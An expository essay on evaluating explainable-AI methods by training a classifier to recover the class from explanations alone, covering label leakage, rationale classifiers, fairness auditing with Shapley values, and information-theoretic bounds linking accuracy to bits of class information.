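# Classifier Accuracy on Explanations as a Measure of Class Information

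## What it means to train a classifier on explanations

Research in explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the predictions of complex machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it develops explanation methods, which take a trained model and one of its predictions and return, for instance, the input picture with the influential regions coloured in. Different methods can return conflicting explanations for the same prediction, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with, because the model's reasoning is itself uncertain. Researchers therefore need indirect tests of quality. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of the papers offered only individual examples as evidence, 58 per cent applied some quantitative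 measure, and 22 per cent included a study with people.

In one of the quantitative tests, the experimenter collects explanations for many predictions and trains a second classifier to recover the class from the explanations alone. If this classifier succeeds on cases outside its training set, the experimenter concludes that the explanations carry information about the class, and sometimes also that they are good explanations. The test takes few resources, needs no human participants and yields a single number, but it is harder to establish what that number measures.

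### The parties and the variables

The *explained model* is the classifier whose predictions the explanations are about. The *explainer* is the procedure that produces an explanation from an input and the explained model. The *evaluator* is a second classifier, which receives the explanation and outputs a class. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is a review that sorts the evaluation measures of 362 publications into 41 groups. It uses "explanandum" for what needs explaining, "explanans" for the information produced, and "explanation" for the process in between. Most other work uses "explanation" for the information produced.

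Four variables describe each case:

- X is the input, such as a photograph.
- Y is the true label.
- Ŷ is the explained model's prediction. If f is the explained model, Ŷ = f(X).
- E is the explanation, which the explainer computes from X and f.

The evaluator is then a function g from explanations to classes. Its *explanation-only accuracy* is the share of held-out cases in which g(E) equals the *target*, which the experimenter must choose to be either Y or Ŷ. The test needs a separate E for every case, because a single explanation of the whole model, such as one decision tree that imitates it everywhere, would give the evaluator the same input each time.

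The two targets can differ widely when a classifier is deliberately bad. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a model on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. For a husky in the snow, Y is husky and Ŷ is wolf, so an explanation that marks the snow is a good guide to Ŷ but a bad one to Y.

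The choice of target therefore changes what a score means. If the explained model is right 80 per cent of the time, an evaluator that recovers Ŷ from every explanation and uses it as a guess at Y will also score only 80 per cent. The score can also exceed the explained model's accuracy. For example, if the explained model labels a husky a wolf but the explanation leaves the ears and muzzle visible in the photograph, an evaluator might correctly identify the husky. A score against the true label thus depends on both the explained model's accuracy and evidence that the model never used.

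The sensible baseline for chance accuracy is the share of the most common class. If nine in ten photographs show wolves, a classifier that always answers "wolf" is right 90 per cent of the time.

### What the evaluator receives

Explanations come in several forms. An *attribution map* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) defines the method behind such a map as a function that turns an input of n numbers into n importance scores. For the husky in the snow, a good map would put its high scores on the snowy pixels. A *mask* reduces each score to one or zero. Here it would have ones on the snowy patches and zeros elsewhere, with no record of what the patches look like.

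An extracted *rationale* is a passage copied verbatim from the input text. From the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", the explainer might keep "the acting is superb" as the reason for a positive verdict. Free-text explanations are new sentences, such as "This is an all black bird with a bright red eye", which *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) gives for a picture of a Bronzed Cowbird. Concept scores assign a number to each of several recognisable properties. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) discusses models that compare regions of a picture with image patches learned in training. Such a model might give a bird 0.9 for a red beak and 0.1 for a long tail.

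These forms differ in how much of X remains in E, which matters a good deal for the test. An evaluator that receives a rationale does ordinary text classification on a shortened text. An evaluator that receives a bare mask has only shapes and positions to work with. Some experimenters multiply the mask by the photograph, which makes high accuracy much less surprising because the task is again image recognition, on a picture with parts removed.

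### The inference under test

Written out, the argument from accuracy to quality has four lines:

1. The evaluator receives E and nothing else about the case.
2. On held-out cases it predicts the class better than chance.
3. So E carries information about the class.
4. So E is a good explanation.

An experimenter can train a classifier on explanations and measure its accuracy. The conclusions that the explanations carry class information and that they are good should be examined separately, because explanations may well carry class information and still be poor.

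If E and the class were independent, no classifier could beat the best constant guess on fresh cases except by luck, so a reliable margin over that guess shows that E carries some information about the class. Accuracy only loosely determines the mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which E reduces uncertainty about the class. It also does not show where the information comes from. The explainer has access to the explained model, and hence to Ŷ, before it produces an explanation, so its choice of which pixels to keep can vary with the class even when the kept pixels are uninformative. The evaluator can learn that pattern. This is label leakage, and Nauta and colleagues point to evidence that the shape of a mask alone can cause it.

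Inferring that an explanation is good from its class information requires the extra premise that class information is what makes an explanation good. The usual definitions of an explanation do not include this premise. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. An explainer that printed only Ŷ would give the evaluator a perfect score against Ŷ, but a reader would learn nothing about why the model made the prediction.

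*Generating Visual Explanations* distinguishes image descriptions, which fit the picture but may not bear on its class, from class definitions, which fit the class but may not match the picture. It requires a visual explanation to discriminate the class and describe the particular image accurately. An explainer could attach the field-guide entry for the Bronzed Cowbird to every picture that the model gives that label. The evaluator would do very well on these texts, but it could not detect a mismatch between the entry and a picture, such as a bird with its eyes shut, because it does not receive the picture.

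Both explainers lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the explained model reached its prediction. Explanation-only accuracy measures whether labels match, and two systems can produce the same labels for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues make this point about a related measure, fidelity, which applies to explanations that are themselves predictors, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network. They write that high agreement between the tree and the network doesn't guarantee that the tree follows the network's reasoning. They cite a theoretical result by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on every data instance but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. In principle, then, a developer could choose maps that plainly reveal the class without changing any predictions.

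*Simulatability* is a different standard, which measures how well a person or a model can predict the explained model's output with the help of an explanation. This seems similar to the evaluator's task when the target is Ŷ, but a simulation test may also supply the input. In that case, the quantity of interest is how much the explanation improves prediction beyond what the input alone allows.

Low accuracy can mislead too. Suppose the snow classifier depends only on the bottom strip of each photograph, and a faithful explainer outputs the same mask for wolves and huskies, with ones on the bottom strip and zeros above. An evaluator trained on these masks can do no better than chance, even though the mask correctly shows which pixels determine the output. Anyone who thinks explanations should answer "why wolf and not husky?" may accept the low score as fair, because the mask is useless for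 answering that question. But if the ones are replaced with the pixel values, the strips become white or dark and accuracy jumps, although the explained model and the selected region are unchanged.

### Where the survey literature puts the test

Nauta and colleagues' survey also connects the test to the question "why this class and not that one?" They divide explanation quality into twelve properties, among them correctness (their word for faithfulness), completeness and compactness. Another is contrastivity, which concerns how well an explanation discriminates between outcomes. They connect it with Tim Miller's view that an explanation accounts for an event relative to some other event that did not occur. Under contrastivity they list *target discriminativeness*, which means that another model should be able to predict the right target from the explanation, either after supervised training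 or through clustering. They found it in nine of the 361 papers they searched for evaluation methods, mostly with text or learned representations as the explanations. One of the nine reverses the test by removing the explanation from the input and measuring how much of the target one can still reconstruct.

Their survey also has a table of the properties each evaluation method can measure. For target discriminativeness, a category they named, the table lists only contrastivity, so the survey does not support treating high explanation-only accuracy as evidence of faithfulness.

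They say they want the property because it implies "informativeness for a downstream prediction task", a phrase they take from *SOM-VAE* (Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues, 2018). SOM-VAE is a neural network that compresses each data point to one node on a two-dimensional grid. In one experiment, Fortuin and colleagues ran it with 16 nodes on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then compared the resulting groups with the true labels. They measured purity, the share of items that belong to the most common class in their group. The standard k-means algorithm reached a purity of 0.690 on the digits, and SOM-VAE did better. Fortuin and colleagues preferred another measure, normalized mutual information, which penalises a large number of groups, because purity is easy to inflate and is always 1 when each item has its own group.

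That experiment has no separate model to explain, and so no Ŷ. The grid is a representation of the data, and it is natural to judge a representation by how useful it is for a later prediction task. An explanation of someone else's classifier has a different purpose, so the same justification does not apply without further argument. One advantage of clustering over a trained evaluator is that the algorithm never receives the labels, so it can succeed only if class differences are already prominent in the explanations.

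Nauta and Seifert recommend the supervised version for part-prototype models. They would put the similarity scores in a table, with one column per learned patch, and train a standard algorithm such as a linear classifier on it. High accuracy would indicate that the scores contain relevant discriminative information about the target. For some of these models, high accuracy is almost guaranteed, because when the explained model's last layer is itself a linear function of the same scores, a copy of that layer is a linear classifier that reproduces Ŷ perfectly. They also mention a more modest use that seems sounder to me, which is to find patches that don't help the new classifier and that the explained model may therefore be able to do without.

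People can serve as the evaluator instead of a classifier. Nauta and Seifert report a small study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues in which participants guessed which class a set of learned patches belonged to. They were right 98 per cent of the time for a model called ProtoPNet and 55 per cent for one called ProtoTree. The gap follows from the models' designs, as the experimenters noted. ProtoPNet learns separate patches for each class, while ProtoTree shares patches between classes, so the patches along one path through its tree need not indicate a single class. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that ProtoTree's explanations misreport its decisions.

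### Other properties with similar names

*Target sensitivity*, which Nauta and colleagues also file under contrastivity, is the property most often confused with target discriminativeness. To test it, the experimenter keeps the input fixed and asks the explainer to explain different classes. DFKI, the German research centre behind the VXAI catalogue of measures, gives the example of an image classifier, where the explanation for "car" should highlight different regions from the explanation for "dog". The experimenter then compares the maps for, say, the most and least likely classes, using a distance or a rank correlation. Low similarity counts as success, and no evaluator is involved. The catalogue calls this property "class discriminativeness", which makes it easy to confuse with target discriminativeness.

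Neither property implies the other. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Nauta and colleagues discuss, showed that some attribution maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without reference to any class or model. Edge maps have no target sensitivity, yet an evaluator trained on edge maps of handwritten digits could learn to classify the digits, since an outline is enough to identify a 7. Conversely, an explainer could output a new random mask for every input and class. Its explanations for "car" and "dog" would differ on any given picture, but there would be no consistent pattern across pictures for the evaluator to learn.

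"Discriminative" can also describe single features. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) studies concept-based explanations from multimodal language models and grades each explanation by the share of its features that are pathognomonic, a medical term for signs that occur in only one disease. A share of 34 to 66 per cent counts as moderately discriminative, and 100 per cent as perfectly so. A trained evaluator can pick up informative combinations of features that such a count may miss. *Generating Visual Explanations* notes that "black" and "red eye" reveal little about the cowbird's class on their own, but the whole sentence identifies it.

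*Separability* has two further meanings. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, treats it as the axiom that non-identical objects must not have identical explanations. An explainer could satisfy this axiom by giving each input a random serial number, but the numbers would not help an evaluator classify new cases. An explainer that gave all wolves one explanation and all huskies another would violate the axiom, yet the evaluator could tell the two classes apart perfectly. Nauta and colleagues paraphrase the axiom more narrowly, requiring instances from different populations to have dissimilar explanations, which is much closer to a statement about classes.

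Conti and colleagues use separability to describe the scores within one attribution map. Because many explainers involve random sampling, the researchers ran each one 50 times on the same input and measured how much the score distributions of different features overlapped. If the scores of the top features stay clearly apart, their ranking is reliable. On two of the four datasets, SHAP, a widely used attribution method, reached the maximum separation of 1 between neighbouring features throughout, because its scores barely changed between runs. An explainer that returned the same well-spaced list of scores for every input would do equally well on this measure, but the evaluator would perform no better than chance.

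## How the test is run and what it has found

Researchers have trained classifiers on explanations to grade explanation methods, to compare trained models and to look for unfair treatment of social groups. The procedure is nearly the same each time:

1. Run the explainer on inputs that the explained model did not see in training. Many models are almost perfect on their training data, so Y and Ŷ would hardly differ there.
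2. Choose the target, either Y or Ŷ.
3. Divide the cases into a training set and a test set, and keep all explanations of one input on the same side. If an explainer produces ten maps of one photograph and they end up in both sets, the evaluator can recognise the photograph and repeat its class.
4. Decide how much of the input the evaluator will see, and train it on the training set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test set, and compare the result with the best constant guess and with the same type of evaluator trained on the raw inputs.

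Some experimenters report the AUC (area under the ROC curve) instead of accuracy. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives a random member of the first class a higher score than a random member of the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 even if one class is much larger than the other.

If the evaluator scores lower on the explanations than on the raw inputs, the explainer removed class information or put it in a form the evaluator can't use. The evaluator can also score higher on the explanations, because they may contain the results of computation the explained model has already done. For example, a linear evaluator may be poor at telling wolves from huskies in photographs but good at it when given attribution maps from a deep network.

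### Choices that change the score

Most attribution methods explain one class at a time, so the experimenter must choose one. Explaining the predicted class gives the explainer access to Ŷ, and explaining the true class gives it access to Y. In the second case, the evaluator may recover Y from the map even where the explained model was wrong. The experimenter can avoid giving the explainer either label by explaining every class and giving the evaluator all the maps in a fixed order. How much the choice of class matters depends on the explainer. *CASE* (2025), a paper on class-sensitive attribution maps, notes that the features supporting different classes may overlap. It uses a statistical test to check whether a method systematically fails to distinguish between the model's top two classes. A method that fails the test gives similar maps for both classes.

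The form of the explanation also affects the difficulty of the task, although experimenters have recovered the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even from bare masks. A map of scores may contain more of the input than it seems to. Shapley values, which the SHAP method estimates, are an example. They divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features, according to each feature's average contribution across all combinations of the others. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is

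S_j = β_j (x_j − μ_j),

where β_j is the model's coefficient, x_j the feature's value and μ_j its average. This is the input itself, shifted and rescaled. An evaluator that receives these values has lost only the features with a coefficient of zero.

Shapley values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose that f(x) is the probability of "wolf" and that the explained model answers "wolf" whenever f(x) exceeds 0.5. A linear evaluator can add up the values with equal weights, compare the total with a threshold and recover the model's answer, Ŷ, every time. This perfect score would depend only on the total, so the evaluator would achieve it even if the explainer assigned importance to the wrong pixels, as long as the total stayed the same. The shortcut fails if the explainer explains whichever class the model predicted, because the total then reflects the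 model's confidence without identifying the class.

The AUC also depends on which classifier is used as the evaluator. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) trained seven types of classifier to predict people's social group from Shapley values. When the explained model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the AUC ranged from 0.634 for a single decision tree to 0.821 for logistic regression, a linear classifier. A small neural network reached 0.804, despite being more flexible than logistic regression. They recommend using the evaluator with the highest AUC, because a weak one can miss information that is present. The experimenter should choose the evaluator on data separate from the test set, since picking the best of seven test scores would favour lucky results.

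### Clustering the explanations, or removing them

The clustering variant groups the explanations without using the labels. In the SOM-VAE experiment, Fortuin and colleagues measured a purity of 0.731 on handwritten digits and 0.678 on clothing. They also grouped the images directly, without first transforming them with a neural network. The version with the network did better, which shows that the learned representation helped. Comparing against raw inputs serves the same purpose when the evaluator is trained. Explanations can contain class information and still have low purity, because the largest differences between items may be in brightness or pose.

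Kindermans and colleagues used the reversed variant, which removes the explanation from the input, in developing PatternNet, an attribution method that tries to separate the part of an input that matters to a neuron, the signal, from the rest. The target is the neuron's output y, a number instead of a class. If S(x) is the estimated signal in input x, their quality measure is

ρ = 1 − max_v corr(y, vᵀ(x − S(x))).

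To compute ρ, one subtracts the estimated signal S(x), finds the weighted sum of the remainder that correlates best with the neuron's output y, and takes one minus that correlation. If S(x) has captured everything relevant, the remainder is useless for predicting y and ρ is close to 1.

Testing the explanation alone and testing the input with the explanation removed can give conflicting results when the input contains evidence for the class in more than one place. In a photograph with snow at the bottom and a pale sky at the top, the snow alone may be enough for the evaluator to recover "wolf". But an evaluator could still recover "wolf" from the sky after the snow is removed, which indicates that the explanation was incomplete. An explanation that keeps the whole photograph would pass both tests, so a removal test needs a limit on how much the explainer may keep. The shape of the hole left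 by removal can also reveal the class.

In *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an explainer around a similar separation. A neural network converts each image into two short lists of numbers, called codes. The class-associated code should hold whatever distinguishes the classes, and the individual code should hold everything else. For a model that classifies faces by gender, lipstick and moustaches belong in the first code, while glasses, background and the outline of the face belong in the second.

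To train the network, Xie and colleagues take two images from different classes, swap their class-associated codes and turn the results back into images. Training penalises the network if a classifier doesn't assign a new image to the class its new code came from, or if another network identifies the image as artificial. A moustache that remained in the individual code might appear next to lipstick from the other image. Such mixtures tend to look artificial, so over many swaps the penalties push class features out of the individual code.

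A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the class, can be used to evaluate these codes. High accuracy on the class-associated codes would confirm that training worked, but it would be weak evidence for anything more, because the penalties already force these codes to determine the class. The individual codes provide a more demanding test, since a random forest that can recover the class from them shows that the separation was incomplete. The choice of classifier to judge the swapped images also matters. If the explained model judges them, as Xie and colleagues allow, the codes reflect its predictions and not necessarily the true labels.

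### Classifiers trained on extracted passages

The test applies most directly to rationales, because an ordinary text classifier can read them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called FRESH, in which a support model learns to classify the full texts and scores the importance of each word. An extractor then keeps only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, which amounted to between 10 and 30 per cent of the text, depending on the dataset. A separate classifier learns the task from the extracted text alone. The support model and the classifier are both versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model, and the target is Y.

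Earlier systems trained the extractor and the classifier together, which is difficult because standard training methods handle the all-or-nothing choice of words badly. FRESH avoids this by training the parts separately, and Jain and colleagues found that it also predicted better than the joint systems. They call the passages faithful by construction because the final classifier sees no other text. However, the passages are faithful only to that classifier. Jain and colleagues say that the importance scores need not identify what the support model used, so if the support model is the one being explained, a high FRESH score does not show that the passages explain its predictions. Even for the final classifier, the guarantee covers only which words were available, not which of them mattered or how.

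Others have nonetheless used FRESH to compare explanation methods. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) describe the performance of a classifier trained only on rationales as a good measure of rationale quality. They trained FRESH classifiers on words selected by five attribution methods. The table gives their results on three sets of reviews in macro F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

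| Dataset | Words kept | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Attention | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 90.1 | 87.7 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2% | 91.1 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 10% | 96.9 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

On IMDB, a classifier given only 2% of the words scored within about three points of one given the full text when scaled attention chose the words. When integrated gradients chose them, the classifier did little better than guessing between two classes. The selection method matters, but the scores don't show why. In the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", a support model that predicts a positive label may highlight "superb" and drop "drags". The final classifier then benefits from the support model's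 prediction as well as from the words. Testing randomly selected words would show how much the selection contributes, but the main comparison of FRESH classifiers doesn't include this test.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also checked whether FRESH agrees with two common measures of faithfulness. Sufficiency measures how well the explained model keeps its prediction when given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness measures how far its confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Both use the explained model unchanged, with no second classifier. The researchers expected attribution methods that did well on these measures to do well in FRESH too. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, only four of the correlations were statistically significant. For sufficiency, they ranged from 0.97, for SST, to −0.67, for a model trained on Yelp and tested on SST.

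This is some evidence that FRESH measures something other than faithfulness, but it is not strong. Each correlation covers only a handful of attribution methods, so it has to be very high to reach significance. The two faithfulness measures also have problems. On unfamiliar data, randomly chosen words sometimes scored as well as words chosen by an attribution method.

In a later experiment on Yelp reviews, a rationale classifier did better than one trained on the full text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports an average of 97.1 for FRESH with DeepLift, against 96.9 for the full text. The rationale contains only words from the review, so if the 0.2 difference is real, it comes from how the words were selected. Selection could help a classifier by removing distracting words or by following a pattern that depends on the class. All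 of these results come from BERT-style models, which are small by current standards, and they may not carry over to newer language models.

### Telling models apart by their explanations

The target need not be a class. An experimenter can train a classifier to identify which of two sets an explanation came from. If the classifier beats chance on new explanations, the two sets have different distributions. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test.

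Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used the idea to measure how much explanations change when a developer trains the same model again. They trained several copies of each neural network, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, a setting that controls how many units the network randomly ignores during training. They then explained the same images with each copy, and trained a logistic regression to identify which of two copies had produced an explanation. If its accuracy is M, the separability of the two copies is

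S = 2 |M − 0.5|,

and the consistency of a type of model is one minus the average S over pairs of copies. Identical explanations give an accuracy of 0.5 and a consistency of 1.

For four convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, the logistic regression identified the source of the SHAP values with accuracies of 0.973 to 0.979. An accuracy of 0.975 gives a separability of 0.95. This type of network had an overall consistency of 0.07, although its copies classified about 99 per cent of the digits correctly. ResNet18, a deeper network, had a consistency of 0. Networks that checked chest X-rays for fluid in the lungs had a consistency of 0.33, and support vector machines, an older and less random type of classifier, had a consistency of 0.94 on the digits.

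Watson and colleagues conclude that retrained networks rely on different features, which they consider a serious problem for medical use. The test supports a weaker conclusion, because a logistic regression can combine tiny differences across hundreds of pixels, including ones no doctor would notice. If one network's maps matched another's except for a faint constant mark in one corner, the regression could separate them perfectly. Watson and colleagues also show examples in which the maps differ over the heart and lungs, and these are more relevant to medical use.

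They also used training accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation, so the logistic regression may have memorised some of the explanations. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the digit result, because each image has only 784 pixels and the standard test set has 10,000 images. X-rays have far more pixels, and accuracy on unseen images would have been a safer measure.

Watson and colleagues also used the class test in the same study, calling it "explanation accuracy". They trained a network with the explained model's architecture to recover the digit or diagnosis from the explanations, and treated higher accuracy as a sign that the explanations were more representative. Explanations can score well on this measure even when the consistency between copies is close to zero, because the digit may be easy to recover from each copy's maps.

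*Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) extends the comparison to networks with different designs. The experimenters collected saliency maps, a type of attribution map for images, from several "primary" networks. They then trained "secondary" networks to identify which primary network had produced each map. The secondary networks succeeded for several saliency methods. Some methods shared fingerprints, while others had their own.

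Fingerprints can also distort an ordinary class test. Suppose an experimenter pools maps from two networks, one of which predicts "wolf" far more often than the other. An evaluator that identifies the network from its fingerprint can predict Ŷ better than chance, even if the maps contain no information about the animal. Testing each network separately removes this clue.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

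Mougan and colleagues developed their test to detect unequal treatment of social groups. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as ethnicity. Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, equal treatment, which requires the whole set of Shapley values to be independent of that attribute. Because the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus a constant, equal treatment implies demographic parity.

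The converse fails because influences can cancel out. For example, a model might add two features, x₁ + x₂. In one group, x₁ is always between −3 and −1 and x₂ is spread around 2, while in the other group the two distributions are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so group membership can't be inferred from the predictions. But the Shapley values of x₁ have different distributions in the two groups, and an evaluator may be able to detect the difference.

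The test, called the Equal Treatment Inspector, divides the data into thirds. The experimenter trains the model to be explained on the first third, without the protected attribute as a feature. The experimenter then computes the model's Shapley values on the second third, trains a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from them, and measures the regression's AUC on the last third. If the explanations and the attribute are independent, the expected AUC is 0.5 for every classifier, so a standard statistical test can determine whether the measured AUC is higher than chance would explain.

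Earlier classifier two-sample tests used accuracy and assumed groups of equal size. Tests that use the AUC don't need that assumption, and in simulations by Mougan and colleagues they were also better at detecting small differences.

On models that predicted income from US census data, the Inspector had an AUC of 0.501 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.494 to 0.507) when people were assigned to groups at random. For real pairs of ethnic categories, the AUC ranged from 0.598 (Black and Mixed) to 0.795 (Asian and Other), and every pair differed significantly from chance. For a model that predicted whether people had a long commute, the AUC for the Asian and Black categories was 0.677 from the explanations but only 0.502 from the predictions, so an audit of the predictions alone would have found no difference between the two groups.

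In a simulation, Mougan and colleagues created data in which one feature correlated with the protected attribute but had no effect on the outcome, so the explained model learned to ignore it. A classifier trained on the raw inputs could still identify the group, but the Inspector stayed near 0.5 because an ignored feature receives Shapley values near zero. The explanations here kept only the information that the explained model used.

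Two later doctoral theses build on this work. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the Inspector as a classifier trained on explanations and argues that accuracy above chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". This is true under the definition of equal treatment, but it does not by itself show that the model is unfair. Suppose a linear model gives everyone the same credit for each hour worked. If one group works longer hours on average, its Shapley values for that feature will be higher, and the Inspector can identify the group even though the model applies the same formula to everyone. The result shows that the model's use of its inputs correlates with group membership. Whether that is unfair depends on whether hours worked are a legitimate basis for the prediction. Ferrara's thesis also includes a method for rankings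 that tests whether dependence on the protected attribute remains after accounting for legitimate features.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, applies the same procedure to models already in use. The classifier now predicts from the explanations whether a case comes from the training data or from new data. If it can tell them apart, the model is using its inputs differently from before, and the operator can learn this before any true labels arrive. Mougan Navarro finds this method more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than methods that compare data distributions. A detected change does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate, because changes in the contributions of individual features can cancel out and leave the predictions unchanged.

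## From accuracy to bits of class information

Experimenters report accuracy or AUC, but they want to know how much information the explanations carry about the class. Information theory measures this in bits. An accuracy figure only narrows the number of bits to a range, which can be surprisingly wide.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the class is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of cases in class y and the sum runs over the classes. It measures uncertainty about the class before any evidence arrives. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If nine in ten animals are wolves, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because "wolf" is usually a correct guess.

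An explanation changes these probabilities, and the new probabilities have an entropy of their own. Its average over all explanations is the conditional entropy H(Y|E), which older papers call the equivocation. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E).

The mutual information between the explanation and the class is zero if the two are independent, and it equals H(Y) if the explanation determines the class. When the target is the explained model's prediction, Ŷ replaces Y throughout.

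For most explanations, nobody can calculate I(E;Y) directly, because that would require the probability of each class given each possible attribution map, and a dataset hardly ever contains the same map twice. Experimenters therefore estimate I(E;Y) from an evaluator's performance.

### The least information an accuracy implies

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. If the evaluator is wrong with probability ε and there are M classes, then

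H(Y|E) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probabilities ε and 1 − ε.

Suppose Ann has the explanation and the evaluator's guess, and Ben has to tell her the true class, which he knows. He first tells her whether the guess is right, which resolves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty. In the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, he also tells her which of the other M − 1 classes is correct, which resolves at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. Ann then knows the class, so her initial uncertainty was at most h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1) bits. *Quantum information theory* proves the inequality in these two steps, using an extra variable that records whether the guess was wrong.

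Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives the least information consistent with the accuracy:

I(E;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1).

With ten equally common classes and an evaluator that is 90 per cent accurate, h(0.1) is 0.47 and 0.1 × log₂ 9 is 0.32, so at most 0.79 bits of uncertainty about the class remain. The explanations therefore carry at least 2.54 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the class.

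Textbooks often use a simpler version of the inequality that gives a weaker lower bound. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states it for equally likely classes, and with logarithms to base 2 it amounts to I ≥ (1 − ε) log₂ M − 1. In the ten-class example, this bound is 1.99 bits. For two classes, it is never above zero, so it is useless.

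The same accuracy can imply different amounts of information, depending on how common each class is. With two equally common classes, 90 per cent accuracy implies at least 0.53 bits. If nine in ten animals are wolves, the minimum is zero, because H(Y) equals h(0.1). Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, describe this case, in which a classifier assigns every member of the minority class to the majority class and its answers carry no information.

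The formula also requires the true error rate, which a test set only estimates. With 1,000 test cases and a measured accuracy of 90 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 88 per cent. At 88 per cent, the guaranteed information in the ten-class example falls from 2.54 to 2.41 bits.

### Why a trained evaluator sets no upper limit

There is also an inequality in the other direction. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, showed that the lowest achievable error rate, ε*, is at most half the conditional entropy. It follows that

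I(E;Y) ≤ H(Y) − 2ε*.

For two classes, the proof is short. Suppose an explanation leaves probability p for "wolf" and 1 − p for "husky". The best guess is the likelier class, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The curve h(p) rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at p = 1, and it is never below the straight lines joining those three points. Those lines are 2 min(p, 1 − p), so the error for this explanation is at most h(p)/2. Averaging over explanations gives the result. Hellman and Raviv extended it to more classes by adding classes one at a time.

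The limit applies to the best possible classifier, which knows the exact probability of each class given each explanation. A trained evaluator may be much worse. If an evaluator reaches 90 per cent on ten classes, substituting its error for ε* gives a maximum of 3.12 bits. But a better evaluator might make no errors, in which case the explanations carry the full 3.32 bits. Hu and Xing give the example of a two-class classifier that is always wrong. Its answers contain complete information about the class, since anyone could swap the labels and always be right. Fano's inequality gives the correct value of 1 bit, but treating the classifier's error as ε* would give a maximum of −1 bit.

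Even the best achievable accuracy doesn't determine the amount of information. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) gives the exact range of conditional entropies for each minimal error rate. The table converts some of these ranges into mutual information.

| Classes | Best achievable accuracy | Least information (bits) | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
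| Two, equally common | 80% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Two, equally common | 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Two, in the ratio 9 to 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Ten, equally common | 20% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Ten, equally common | 90% | 2.54 | 3.12 |

When wolves outnumber huskies 9 to 1, an accuracy of 90 per cent is no better than always guessing "wolf", yet the explanations may still be informative. Suppose 80 per cent of them show beyond doubt that the animal is a wolf, while the rest leave wolf and husky equally likely. The best accuracy is still 80 + 10 = 90 per cent, but the average uncertainty about the class has fallen from 0.47 to 0.20 bits. A chance-level score is therefore weaker evidence that explanations lack class information than a good score is that they contain it.

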